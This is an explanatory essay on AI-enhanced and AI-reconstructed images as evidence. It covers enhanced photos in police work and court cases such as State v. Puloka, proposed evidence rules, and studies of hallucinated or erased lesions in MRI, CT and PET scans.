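A defendant can challenge an enhanced image only if someone reveals that it exists. In *Digital Parallel Construction*, a column for defence lawyers, Resch describes how police could leave such an image out of their report. A camera records a getaway car at night, but its number plate is too blurred to read. An investigator runs the video through consumer software, which returns a readable plate. The police look up the owner, search the car and find evidence. In their report, they write only that officers identified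 the vehicle after reviewing surveillance footage.

An enhanced image of a license plate can affect whether a search was legal, even if the jury never sees the image and the evidence found in the car is sound. In the United States, police generally need a good enough reason to search, and a judge who issues a warrant relies on the officer's account of that reason. If an officer swears to having read a plate that was unreadable in the recording, the judge can't assess how reliable the reading was. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can challenge a warrant based on deliberate or reckless falsehoods. The court removes the false statement and asks whether the remaining facts justified the search. Resch suggests that courts treat the software like an informant, asking what its output was based on, how reliable it is and whether independent evidence supported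 it.

His number-plate case is hypothetical, but he also gives a real example, Nijeer Parks. A facial recognition search led New Jersey police to Parks, and they arrested him in 2019 over an incident in a town he said he had never visited. He spent months fighting the charges before they were dismissed. Parks's case shows that police can treat a software lead as an identification, but it is not evidence that they conceal enhanced images. Nobody knows how often police do that, partly because concealed uses are hard to count.

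Keeping the original and a log of each processing step would solve much of the problem with little effort. It would also help investigators. If the log showed that the last digit of a license plate might be a 3 or an 8, they could look up both cars.

### Pictures shown to the public

The best-known recent cases began with members of the public, who can now enhance a police photograph in seconds.

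On 11 September 2025, the day after a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in Utah, the FBI released grainy stills of a man it wanted to identify. People on the social network X replied with sharpened versions, some made by the site's chatbot, Grok. The software had smoothed his face and changed the design on his shirt, and one version made him look much older than the 22-year-old whom police later arrested. A sheriff's office in Utah shared one of these pictures before adding a note that it appeared to be AI-enhanced. The office had spread a false likeness during a manhunt, though there is no sign that this delayed the arrest. Prosecutors say the suspect's mother recognised him from a photograph in the news. People who know a face well may need very little detail to recognise it, while strangers are more likely to rely on details the software has added.

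In January 2026, a federal immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in the videos, so people asked Grok to remove it. Grok invented every feature below the eyes in the resulting portraits, and any other nose or jaw would have fitted the recording equally well. The portraits spread with the name Steve Grove, and two men with that name, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune* and the owner of a gun shop in Missouri, had to deny being the agent. The portraits gave people a face to connect with the accusation, though they may not have caused it, since it isn't clear where the name came from.

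Federal agents killed Alex Pretti in the same city on 24 January. Someone enhanced a blurry frame from a video of the moments before the shooting, and the resulting image, in which one agent had no head, spread widely. Pretti had been holding a phone, but some people who saw the enhanced image mistook the phone for a gun. This was a serious error because the main question about his death was whether he was threatening the agents. Senator Dick Durbin displayed the image on the Senate floor, and his office later said that staff had not realised it was altered.

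In the summer of 2025, police in Westbrook, Maine, posted a photograph of drugs they had seized. An officer had used an AI program to add the department's badge to one corner of the picture. The program also redrew the drugs' packaging, which the officer had not requested, and garbled its lettering. The department at first insisted that the picture was genuine, then apologised and invited journalists to see the real drugs.

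Police in Goodyear, Arizona, deliberately used an image generator and told the public they had done so. The department's forensic artist, Mike Bonasera, drew a suspect from a witness's description, then used ChatGPT to turn the drawing into a photorealistic portrait. He said that people paid more attention to these portraits than to pencil drawings. News reports on the practice describe no mistaken arrest, but getting more tips doesn't mean getting more correct ones. A pencil drawing leaves skin texture and the exact shape of an ear vague because the witness didn't describe them. ChatGPT fills in these details, and someone who knows the culprit may rule him out because the ear is wrong.

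### The zoom dispute in the Rittenhouse trial

Lawyers were arguing over invented pixels in court before generative enhancement was common. In November 2021 Kyle Rittenhouse stood trial for shooting three men, two of whom died, during unrest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. He claimed self-defence. The prosecution used a drone video in which he was only a few pixels tall to argue that he had raised his rifle before the first man chased him.

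At the Rittenhouse trial, a prosecutor wanted to enlarge a video on an iPad by spreading two fingers. The defence objected that the iPad used artificial intelligence and "logarithms", apparently meaning algorithms, to create what it thought was there. The judge told the prosecution to prove that zooming did not alter the picture and allowed a short break to find an expert. The prosecution did not produce one in time, so it showed the video without zooming. Later, a specialist from the state crime laboratory presented enlarged stills made by interpolation in a forensic program, and the judge admitted them. The jury acquitted Rittenhouse on all counts.

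The defence was wrong about how an ordinary zoom works. Interpolation isn't trained on pictures of rifles, so it can't add a barrel on the grounds that men in that posture usually hold one. But it does add pixels that the camera didn't record. If a dark pixel with a value of 0 lies beside a bright one of 200, interpolation may put a grey pixel of 100 between them and make a thin dark object look wider. The common bicubic method can also leave faint halos along sharp edges. These effects matter when a judgement about whether a rifle is raised depends on a few pixels, so asking for an expert was reasonable.

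An expert can settle this sort of dispute because anyone with the recording and the formula can recompute every new pixel. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, only repeats recorded pixels as larger blocks, which look crude but can't be mistaken for fine details such as eyelashes.

### *State v. Puloka*

The leading American ruling on AI-enhanced video came from a trial court in King County, Washington, on 29 March 2024. Joshua Puloka faced three counts of murder over a 2021 shooting. He claimed that he had tried to calm a fight, fired in self-defence and hit two bystanders by accident. A witness had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the original video was already in evidence when the defence asked to add an enhanced version, because the original had motion blur and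 many blocky edges.

The defence's witness was Brian Racherbaeumer, a filmmaker who had worked with video since 1993. He had processed the recording with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program, and then with Adobe Premiere Pro. He testified that Topaz had increased the resolution and sharpened and smoothed edges. According to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*, he acknowledged that he had no forensic training. He did not know which videos Topaz had been trained on or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were opaque and proprietary.

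The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about 300 times in ten years, roughly half of them for the defence. He told the court that Topaz had increased the number of pixels about sixteenfold by a method that no forensic video expert had reviewed. He also found that it had changed the shapes and colours of objects.

Fredericks also objected that the enhancement had removed traces of how each frame was stored. Phones store some video frames in full and most of the others as changes from neighbouring frames. An analyst wants to know which kind a frame is, because detail carried over from another frame may not show what was happening at that instant.

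Washington courts use the test from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case about an early lie detector. Whoever offers evidence from a new scientific technique must show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique. The two sides disagreed about which community was relevant. Filmmakers use Topaz widely, but Judge Leroy McCullough held that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who had not reviewed the method, could not reproduce its results and did not accept it. The defence cited no appeals court ruling that approved such video and offered no evidence that anyone had tested the program's accuracy.

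This was enough to exclude the video, but the judge also relied on Washington's rules on expert testimony, relevance and unfair prejudice. He wrote that the enhanced video used "opaque methods" to present the AI model's version of events instead of faithfully showing what had happened. According to Gizmodo, he also feared it would confuse the issues and muddle the eyewitness testimony. The jury, which saw only the original video, convicted Puloka in May 2024, and in June the court sentenced him to life in prison without parole.

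The sixteenfold increase in pixels has become the best-known fact about the case, but it is the weakest reason to distrust the video. Enlarging a frame four times in each direction always gives sixteen pixels for every recorded one, even with the nearest-neighbour method that Fredericks recommended. Resch, in *When AI Invents the Pixels*, suggests asking an opposing expert whether the software created about fifteen new pixels for each original, but an expert who had used an approved method would also have to answer yes. A better question is what determined the new pixels' values.

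Lack of reproducibility is a stronger objection, but it is also incomplete. Resch notes that the same program may produce different results on the same video. Many networks, however, return the same picture every time, so if one turns a certain blurred 4 into a 9, other experts who repeat the process will get the same wrong digit.

The changed shapes and colours were the best evidence against the video. Fredericks could find them without knowing what had happened, by comparing the enhanced frames with the recorded ones. But that comparison would not have exposed false detail that fitted the blur, so a court that relies on it alone may admit such detail.

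### Rulings before and after Puloka

Washington's Court of Appeals had accepted enhanced images earlier, in *State v. Hayden* (1998), when it applied the *Frye* test to prints from a bloodstained bedsheet. An analyst had used software to filter out the fabric's weave and colour so that the ridges stood out. The court accepted the images because the process removed distractions without adding ridges.

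Six years later, in *State v. Swinton*, the Supreme Court of Connecticut approved enhanced photographs of a bite mark on a murder victim because the witness who made them could explain and demonstrate the process. It found that the prosecution had not laid enough foundation for another set of images, which placed the defendant's teeth over the mark. The conviction stood until new DNA evidence undermined it, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2018. The software may have shown the mark faithfully, but the dentist who attributed it to Alfred Swinton was wrong.

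*Puloka* doesn't bind other courts, because a trial judge decided it. Resch, writing around the start of 2026, found no published American decision that approved generative enhancement of trial video or contradicted *Puloka*. He also cites Cohen and colleagues' theorem on realism and uncertainty, although it can't show that a particular video contains a false detail. *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* (Newman, 2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the ruling but expected courts to accept similar technology once it had improved.

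The ruling may also help defendants less consistently than it appears to. Prosecutors opposed the enhanced video in *Puloka*, and the defendant lost evidence he thought would help him. Resch now urges defence lawyers to use the same reasoning against prosecutors. A strict test protects defendants when the state wants to show a sharpened face, but it also applies when a defendant believes a sharper video would support self-defence.

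### A generated victim in Arizona

On 30 September 2026 an appeal court in Arizona ruled on a video that people sometimes group with enhanced evidence. Gabriel Horcasitas had shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage confrontation in 2021. At the sentencing in 2025, Pelkey's sister played a video in which an AI likeness of him spoke to the court about forgiveness. Judge Todd Lang replied, "I love that AI," according to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had requested.

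An Arizona appeal court upheld Horcasitas's manslaughter conviction but cancelled the sentence, because the judge had relied on an unreliable AI video of the victim. Horcasitas will be sentenced again. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the court noted that no earlier Arizona case had dealt with an AI depiction of a victim.

The video used Pelkey's picture and voice to create a speech he had never given, so there was no original to compare it with. In *Puloka*, by contrast, an analyst could compare each enhanced frame with the frame the phone had recorded. The Arizona ruling therefore provides little guidance on how accurate an enlargement has to be.

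The Pelkey case does bear on whether disclosure works. The likeness opened with a statement that it was recreated with AI, and nobody in the courtroom could have thought that Pelkey was alive. The judge still said that the forgiveness it expressed felt genuine and reflected Pelkey's character. Viewers in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments were also influenced by videos they knew were fake. If a trained judge can treat generated words as evidence of a man's character, jurors may rely on generated detail in an enhanced image even after a warning.

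### Proposed Rule 707

In federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. An expert who relies on AI enhancement has to meet that standard. It is less clear what happens if a police officer presents the enhanced image after running the software with no knowledge of how it works.

A proposed Rule 707, which the judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would close this gap. It would apply the expert standard to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The rule could well cover an enlarged face offered as proof of what the suspect looked like. It would have made no difference in *Puloka*, even if a federal court had heard the case, because both sides called experts.

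Commenters disagreed about whether the rule was needed and what it would do. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* sets out the argument for it, that parties could otherwise use AI to avoid the scrutiny human experts face. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the rulemakers that such evidence was already reaching criminal courts without experts. Others thought it was too early for a rule. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026) described the five lawyers who testified at a January 2026 hearing as sceptical.

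Two groups that often have different aims objected to proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 on similar grounds. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) argued that a rule for evidence offered without experts would encourage prosecutors to save money by not hiring any (*Comments on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 707*, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for business interests, argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence (*WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI*, 2026).

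The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules responded with a new draft on 7 May 2026. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" because most commenters had found the old term too broad. The party offering the evidence would have to notify the other side and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system works, although in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

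A note to the draft lists factors for a judge to consider. The most relevant to an enhanced video are whether the training data suit the people in the case, whether anyone has tested the program in similar conditions, whether others can reproduce the result and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system. If nobody can explain the process, the court should usually find it unreliable, but studies showing a low error rate could justify the opposite finding.

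The note does not specify how to count errors in a picture. A program may get 99 per cent of pixels nearly right and still change the one digit that matters. The error rate for image enhancement would have to measure how often enhanced images give the wrong answer to the question before the jury, such as whether a man was holding a gun.

The committee decided to consult technical experts in the autumn, and did not adopt the new draft or ask for new comments on it. The revised text would need another round of public comment before it could take effect. The committee also held back a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. Under that draft, a party who calls an item fabricated would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. An enlargement passed off as the original recording might fall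 under this rule, since the draft covers items fabricated "in whole or in part".

The committee met in Boston on 15 October and heard a panel on deepfakes. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that Shira Anderson of OpenAI did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images reliably in future. The latest draft note on deepfakes listed possible warning signs, including missing metadata and a missing original file. A missing original would matter most for an enhanced picture, because nobody can check what the software changed without it.

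The committee also had a survey of federal judges, in which 15 of the 931 who replied (1.6 per cent) had dealt with a claim that a photograph, video or recording was a deepfake. This supports waiting, but the survey didn't cover disputes over acknowledged enhancement, or state courts such as the one that decided *Puloka*. By the autumn neither draft had become a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the rules are adopted, they will govern federal court proceedings, not how police find suspects.

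### An aid beside the original

Supporters of admitting enhanced images can make a more modest argument than the defence did in *Puloka*. The jury would see the original first, then the enhanced version beside it, and an expert would explain the difference. The enhanced version would be a visual aid, like a diagram of the crime scene. A federal rule in force since December 2024 allows illustrative aids that help jurors understand the evidence, but ordinarily keeps them out of the jury room.

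This argument has some merit, because a recording can contain information that people fail to see. Ten noisy frames of a parked car may together show a number plate that can't be read in any single frame, and a program that combines them is using evidence from the camera. Also, if courts excluded every learned method, jurors who see only a smear might fill it in with their own guesses, which nobody can cross-examine.

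Resch replies that an image offered as an aid must still be accurate. A demonstrative exhibit must fairly represent what it claims to show, and a video with invented detail does not fairly represent the recording. He also argues that such a video is closer to an expert's reconstruction than to a "duplicate" under the federal rules, which generally treat an accurate copy as equal to the original. The party offering the video must therefore defend the method.

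The comparison with a diagram is also weak, because a sharpened video looks like a better recording of the event, while nobody mistakes a diagram for a photograph. When PULSE gave Barack Obama a white face, seeing the original beside it helped people reject the result because they knew what he looked like. Jurors seldom know the person in the video, and once they have seen a gun in his hand in the sharpened version, they may also see one in the blurry original.

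Topaz Labs, which made the software used in *Puloka*, gave similar advice. In March 2024 it wrote on its forum that it did "not recommend" its video program for forensic or legal use. The warning may partly reflect a wish to avoid liability, and it doesn't rule out other programs built and tested for such use.

Such a test would have to measure what viewers conclude, because a picture can be more accurate on average and still mislead them about the point in dispute. Researchers could film 200 staged scenes with the same model of phone, at the same distance and in similar light, with someone holding a gun in half of them and a phone in the other half. Some viewers would see only the original video and others would see both versions. Suppose the first group mistakes 20 of the 100 phones for guns. If the second group mistakes only five and recognises as many real guns as the first, the enhancement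 helps viewers tell guns from phones. If it mistakes 30 and is more confident, the enhancement is dangerous even if every frame looks better. The defence in *Puloka* had no such test.

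## Reconstructed and enhanced medical scans

Unlike a video, a medical scan has no original that anyone could look at. An MRI scanner records radio signals that give the strength of an image's spatial frequencies. A CT scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam passes through the body along thousands of lines, and a PET scanner counts pairs of gamma rays from a radioactive tracer. A computer has to turn these measurements into a picture, so medicine has always accepted some inference. The essay *Artificial intelligence – the emperor's new clothes?* (2024) points out that the older algorithms also distort the body, for instance around steel screws, and that nobody classed those distortions as hallucinations.

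Learned reconstruction lets hospitals produce scans from fewer measurements. An MRI scanner collects spatial frequencies one line at a time at a fixed rate, so recording a quarter of the lines takes roughly a quarter of the time and gives patients less time to move. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (Safari, Eidex and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 15 to 20 per cent of brain-imaging examinations need repeat scans. In CT and PET, measuring less means a lower radiation dose.

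### How much the prior supplies

Reconstruction software works from the scanner's measurements. Many MRI networks alternate between cleaning up the image and correcting it so that its spatial frequencies match the recorded ones. The prior then supplies only what the measurements don't determine. This is less than the number of skipped lines suggests, because the scanner's several receiver coils, each most sensitive to a different part of the body, provide some of the missing information.

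Enhancement software starts from a finished image without the measurements behind it, so it can't check its output against them. It may remove noise, sharpen edges or correct blur from a patient's movement. In *Global-Token U-Net with Hybrid Loss for Trustworthy Medical Image Super-Resolution*, Shang, Xu and Wang (2026) enlarged photographs of the retina eightfold in each direction, producing 64 output pixels for every input pixel. They judged trustworthiness by shrinking the result and comparing it with the input. This is the data-consistency check again, and a false blood vessel can pass the check if it averages out when the picture is shrunk.

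Translation software uses one type of scan to generate another that was never taken, such as a PET image from an MRI scan. MRI mainly shows anatomy, while PET shows how tissue is working. Tissue can begin to fail before its shape changes, and then the MRI scan doesn't show the failure, so the software has to fill in the PET image from its prior. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, think translation may be better suited to supporting tasks, such as estimating how much radiation the body absorbs so that software can correct a real PET scan.

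This order is only a rough guide. Light noise removal on a finished image may add less invented detail than reconstructing an image from an eighth of the usual measurements.

### How a prior can erase a lesion

Suppose a certain lesion occurs in 1 of 200 patients, and a fast scan records a faint trace that is ten times as probable with the lesion as without it. The odds of a lesion before the scan are 1 to 199. Bayes' rule multiplies them by ten:

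1/199 × 10 = 10/199

That is a probability of 10/209, or about 5 per cent. Among 209 patients with the same trace, ten have the lesion.

Software that returns the most probable image shows healthy tissue for all 209 patients, which is correct for 199 of them but erases the lesions in the other 10. Software that samples at random from the posterior shows the lesion in about one run in twenty, so a radiologist who sees a single run will usually see no lesion. The average of the possible scenes contains the lesion at a twentieth of its true contrast, which is probably too faint to notice. Even a calibrated range for each pixel may leave the lesion out, because a 90 per cent range can exclude a 5 per cent possibility.

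A doctor would want to know about a 5 per cent chance of a tumour. If missing a tumour does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary second scan, a second scan is worthwhile whenever the probability of a tumour is above 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. The clean image leaves out the 5 per cent chance that would justify ordering one.

The radiologist may also have information that the software lacks. If the patient's symptoms had already raised the chance of a lesion to 1 in 5, the same tenfold evidence would raise it to 71 per cent. But the software used a prior of 1 in 200 and removed the trace, so the radiologist can't combine it with the symptoms.

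Even a rare lesion will usually appear if the evidence for it is strong. If the data favoured it by 10,000 to one, its probability would be 98 per cent and all three kinds of answer would normally show it. The lesions most likely to be left out are both rare and faint, and taking fewer measurements makes more lesions faint.

### Tumours added and removed

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, deliberately made software erase tumours. They used CycleGAN to translate brain MRI images from one type, FLAIR, into another, T1. CycleGAN doesn't need matched pairs of training images. It trains two networks that translate in opposite directions. A discriminator compares each network's output with real images of the target type, and passing an image through both networks has to return the original.

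The researchers had 1,700 slices from simulated brain scans, half of them with tumours. They kept half of the FLAIR training images healthy but varied the share of T1 training images with tumours from 0 to 100 per cent in 11 steps. They also trained two other kinds of network on matched pairs with the same 11 shares, for 33 models in all. A small classifier then labelled each model's translations of 300 new slices as healthy or not.

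The share of CycleGAN's translations that showed tumours rose with the share of T1 training images that did. It removed tumours from patients' scans when trained only on healthy T1 images, and added them to scans of healthy brains when trained only on tumour images. Requiring the network to translate each image back to the original didn't prevent this, because a network can hide the information it needs to do so in the translated image. A network trained only on pixel error, with no discriminator to reward realism, was the most consistent and failed badly only when its training images contained no tumours.

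Cohen, Luck and Honari fairly called their main example a "caricature". Nobody would build a medical product from tumour images alone, and the classifier that stood in for a doctor was only 80 per cent accurate. They still advised doctors not to interpret translated images directly. An ordinary training collection can be unbalanced in the same way, though less severely, because any rare disease will be scarce in it.

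### Small changes in the data

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, looked for a different weakness. They tested six networks that reconstruct MRI or CT images. For each network *f*, with recorded data *y* and forward model *A*, they could search for a small change *r* to the scene that made

‖*f*(*y* + *Ar*) − *f*(*y*)‖

as large as possible. Changes that were almost invisible in the scene produced severe errors in several networks' output, and some of these errors could pass for anatomy. A conventional method that had learned nothing from other scans was hardly affected by the same changes.

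Another test added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the scans. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost all of these details. An MRI network trained on heart scans preserved them, although it had never seen such symbols and was working from a quarter of the usual measurements. So a learned prior doesn't necessarily erase unfamiliar details. But the same MRI network was among those most disrupted by tiny changes, so passing one test didn't mean a network would pass the other.

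Three of the networks also produced worse images when they received more measurements than they were trained on, so a hospital that changed its scanner settings to improve its images could have degraded them.

Searching for the most damaging change doesn't show how often such changes occur by chance. Antun and colleagues left that question open and called for large statistical tests of each network.

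### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

A public contest tested reconstruction methods on ordinary scans. Facebook's AI laboratory and New York University's medical school gave participants data from 7,299 brain scans and held back the complete measurements for 894 of them. Eight groups submitted 19 sets of reconstructions. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes three tracks: reconstruction from a quarter of the usual measurements, from an eighth, and from a quarter on scanners made by companies whose machines had supplied none of the training data.

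The organisers first ranked the entries by structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares an image's local patterns of brightness with those of the full scan and equals 1 for a perfect match. Six radiologists then ranked the best three entries in each track on six cases by how well they showed the disease. In 16 of the 18 cases, the entry with the highest SSIM also got the radiologists' best rating.

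But images with high scores could still show false anatomy. With only a quarter of the measurements, one network drew a blood vessel that wasn't there, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. With an eighth, another drew a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. Some networks turned an abnormality into a normal-looking blood vessel or brain fold. Muckley and colleagues noted that these images had high SSIM scores and called such features unacceptable.

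SSIM also penalised a harmless difference from the reference images. One team made the empty air around the head almost perfectly black, while the reference images had noise there. This lowered the team's score by about 0.3 points, whereas a false vessel in the brain barely changed the score. The gap between first and third place at a quarter of the measurements was only 0.005.

Several radiologists said they wouldn't accept any images made from an eighth of the measurements, or any from the unfamiliar scanners. With a quarter of the measurements from familiar scanners, they often saw little difference between the finalists. These results are for networks from 2020, and the organisers simulated the fast scans by deleting data from slow ones. The problem with the scores has persisted. *Deep Learning for Brain MRI Artifact Correction* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of software that removes artefacts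 from brain scans. The studies' average SSIM was 0.92, but the review found that researchers had not adequately measured hallucination.

### Can radiologists still find the disease?

In later studies, radiologists have made diagnoses from accelerated scans, often with reassuring results. Van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, studied 120 men, 25 of whom had significant prostate cancer. Eight experienced radiologists read normal-speed scans and simulated scans three and six times as fast. At six times the speed, a scan that normally takes 3 to 9 minutes would take about 30 to 90 seconds.

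The radiologists gave each man a score for suspicion of cancer. The main measure was the chance that a man with cancer gets a higher score than a man without it. This was 0.86 at normal speed, 0.82 at three times the speed and 0.80 at six times. If speed had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance in about 8 per cent of such studies, so by the usual standard they were not significant. When radiologists could also use a second type of MRI image, taken at normal speed, the figures were 0.88, 0.86 and 0.85.

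This doesn't establish that the fast scans were as good as the normal ones. The 95 per cent range for the effect of sixfold acceleration ran from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.12, and a loss of 0.12 would matter to patients. The radiologists also rated the overall quality of the sixfold images slightly higher than that of the normal ones (2.81 against 2.74 out of 4), so their ratings didn't indicate the possible decline.

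*Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* (Ursprung, Agrotis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 33 studies. Thirteen examined how radiologists scored the suspicion of cancer, and most of these found good agreement or no significant difference between deep learning reconstructions and conventional images. Only one found that the deep learning reconstructions significantly raised the scores. But diagnostic software did worse on these reconstructions even when they looked as good as conventional images or better, probably because it had been trained on conventional ones.

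Other studies report gains. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (2025), three readers looked for cancer that had spread to the brain. Adding learned super-resolution to a learned reconstruction raised their average detection score from 0.797 to 0.842, and each reader marked fewer false lesions. This is evidence against the assumption that sharper medical images always contain more mistakes.

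Some reader studies provide weaker support because their readers mostly rate how the images look. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (2025) had four neuroradiologists rate 113 pairs of image sets from 26 patients. In *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026), two neuroradiologists gave similar scores to full scans and to scans reconstructed from half the data, including for how clearly they could see the brain's grey matter, white matter and fluid spaces. A reconstruction could show all of these clearly and still leave out a small stroke.

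### A smooth image with less in it

A Norwegian CT study shows why appearance is a poor guide. Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, scanned 44 people whose cancer had spread to the liver. Each person had three scans during one injection of contrast dye, at standard, medium and low radiation doses. The team reconstructed every scan with both a conventional method and deep learning software, and two radiologists searched the images without being told which was which. The table covers the 233 lesions no larger than 10 millimetres. Noise is in the standard units of CT brightness, and a lesion counts as found if either radiologist marked it.

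| Average dose (milligrays) | Reconstruction | Noise in the liver | Small lesions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.2 | Conventional | 11.2 | 185 (79%) |
| 14.2 | Learned | 7.0 | 184 (79%) |
| 7.8 | Conventional | 13.5 | 130 (56%) |
| 7.8 | Learned | 8.1 | 128 (55%) |
| 5.1 | Conventional | 15.4 | 102 (44%) |
| 5.1 | Learned | 8.8 | 105 (45%) |

At the lowest dose, the learned images were smoother than conventional images at the full dose, yet the radiologists missed more than half of the small lesions. The learned software didn't cause these misses, since the radiologists did just as badly with conventional images at the same dose. But it removed the grain that would have shown a radiologist that the scan contained less information.

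The comparison may exaggerate the loss somewhat because the radiologist who decided which lesions were real relied partly on the standard-dose scans. The drop was small and not significant for lesions larger than 10 millimetres. An earlier study, *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* (2024), found that learned software helped one of two readers find more lesions at a single dose. Learned reconstruction may therefore make existing evidence easier to see, but it is much less certain that it can replace evidence the scanner never collected.

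### What small studies miss

Most reader studies are too small to detect whether reconstruction or enhancement erases rare lesions. If a lesion occurs in 1 of 200 patients, a study of 120 consecutive patients has a 55 per cent chance of including nobody who has it. In the review by Ursprung and colleagues, half of the studies of the main type of prostate image had 46 participants or fewer. A researcher who wanted 100 examples would need about 20,000 patients, or would have to recruit people already known to have the lesion.

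Common diseases pose a similar difficulty. If software erased one cancer in ten, there would still be a 7 per cent chance that it erased none of the cancers in a study of 25.

The standard of truth can also hide errors. In many of the prostate studies, doctors used the conventional scan to decide where to take a biopsy. If both scans missed a cancer, nobody took a sample from it and the study counted both as correct. If only the learned image showed a cancer, the study might have counted it as a false alarm. The second error makes the new method look worse than it is, so the bias can run in either direction. Ursprung and colleagues also found signs that studies with favourable results were more likely to be published.

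Many studies simulate a fast scan by discarding data from a slow one, as van Lohuizen and colleagues did. The two images are closely comparable because they show the same patient at the same moment. But the simulation misses some features of a real fast scan, including its main advantage, which is that the patient has less time to move.

### The DREAM report

In February 2026, ten researchers in nuclear medicine and related fields tried to settle what "hallucination" should mean in PET and SPECT, another method that images a radioactive tracer. In their position paper, the DREAM report, they note that existing definitions conflict. Some cover only added tissue, others also cover missing lesions, and some apply to any false structure, whether or not AI produced it.

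Xia and colleagues defined hallucinations narrowly, as "AI-fabricated abnormalities or artifacts that appear visually realistic and highly plausible" but are false. They used terms borrowed from psychology for other errors.

| Term | Meaning in the DREAM report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A plausible abnormality or artefact that isn't there | A small false hot spot in the liver |
| Illusion | A misreading of something that is there | Normal tissue in place of a real lesion, or a whole image that is slightly too bright |
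| Delusion | A large, implausible invention | An extra organ |

If no true image exists for comparison, the definition instead covers structures that the measurements don't support. So if the software adds a lesion without that support and the patient does have one there, the lesion counts as a hallucination only when there is no reference scan to confirm it.

The paper's examples come from three kinds of software. Programs that remove noise added false lesions to a PET scan and caused a false positive in a heart scan. Programs that correct for the body's absorption of radiation without the usual CT scan created a false abnormality in a brain scan and a false negative in a heart scan. Programs that translate one type of scan into another also made errors. In one case, a PET image made from an MRI scan showed too much sugar uptake at the side of the brain, which could lead a doctor to misjudge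 whether the patient has Alzheimer's disease.

Xia and colleagues propose several ways to test for hallucinations:

- **With a reference scan.** The "hallucination index" adds noise to the reference until it is as noisy as the AI image, then measures how far apart the two distributions are. Researchers can also compare numerical features of a chosen region, such as its texture, in both images.
- **Without a reference scan.** One method compares a network's internal responses to an image with a stored set of responses known to be free of hallucinations. The stored set works for only one network, so it can't rank competing programs. Another estimates how precisely several methods measure a quantity when nobody knows its true value, but it assumes a straight-line relation that generative models may not follow.
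- **By clinical task.** Experts draw a box around each suspected hallucination, grade its severity and describe it in a few words. Researchers can also check whether the image still leads to the right diagnosis.
- **By automatic detector.** This would require a large collection of images with marked hallucinations, and the authors knew of none in nuclear medicine.

### Why erased lesions belong in the count

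The narrow definition is defensible. In ordinary English, someone who fails to see a chair isn't hallucinating. Using different names for invented and missing detail can also help researchers measure each error. Xia and colleagues agree that missing lesions matter to patients.

Even so, leaving erased lesions out is a mistake. Software that removes a lesion has to draw something in its place, and that healthy tissue is as invented as a false tumour would be. In the fastMRI challenge, networks turned abnormalities into vessels and folds that didn't exist. Under the DREAM definition, it is unclear whether that is a hallucination or an illusion. The paper's own examples also show that added signal can hide disease. The false negative in the heart scan came from software that overestimated the amount of tracer, and extra sugar uptake at the side of the brain could hide Alzheimer's disease, which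 typically lowers uptake there.

Bad software could also score well under this definition. A program that replaced every unusual feature with healthy tissue would have no hallucinations, much as a program that leaves the null space empty has a clean null-space map. Xia and colleagues recommend averaging several runs to suppress false details. In the earlier example, averaging would also fade the real lesion to a twentieth of its contrast, but a count of hallucinations would reflect only the reduction in false details.

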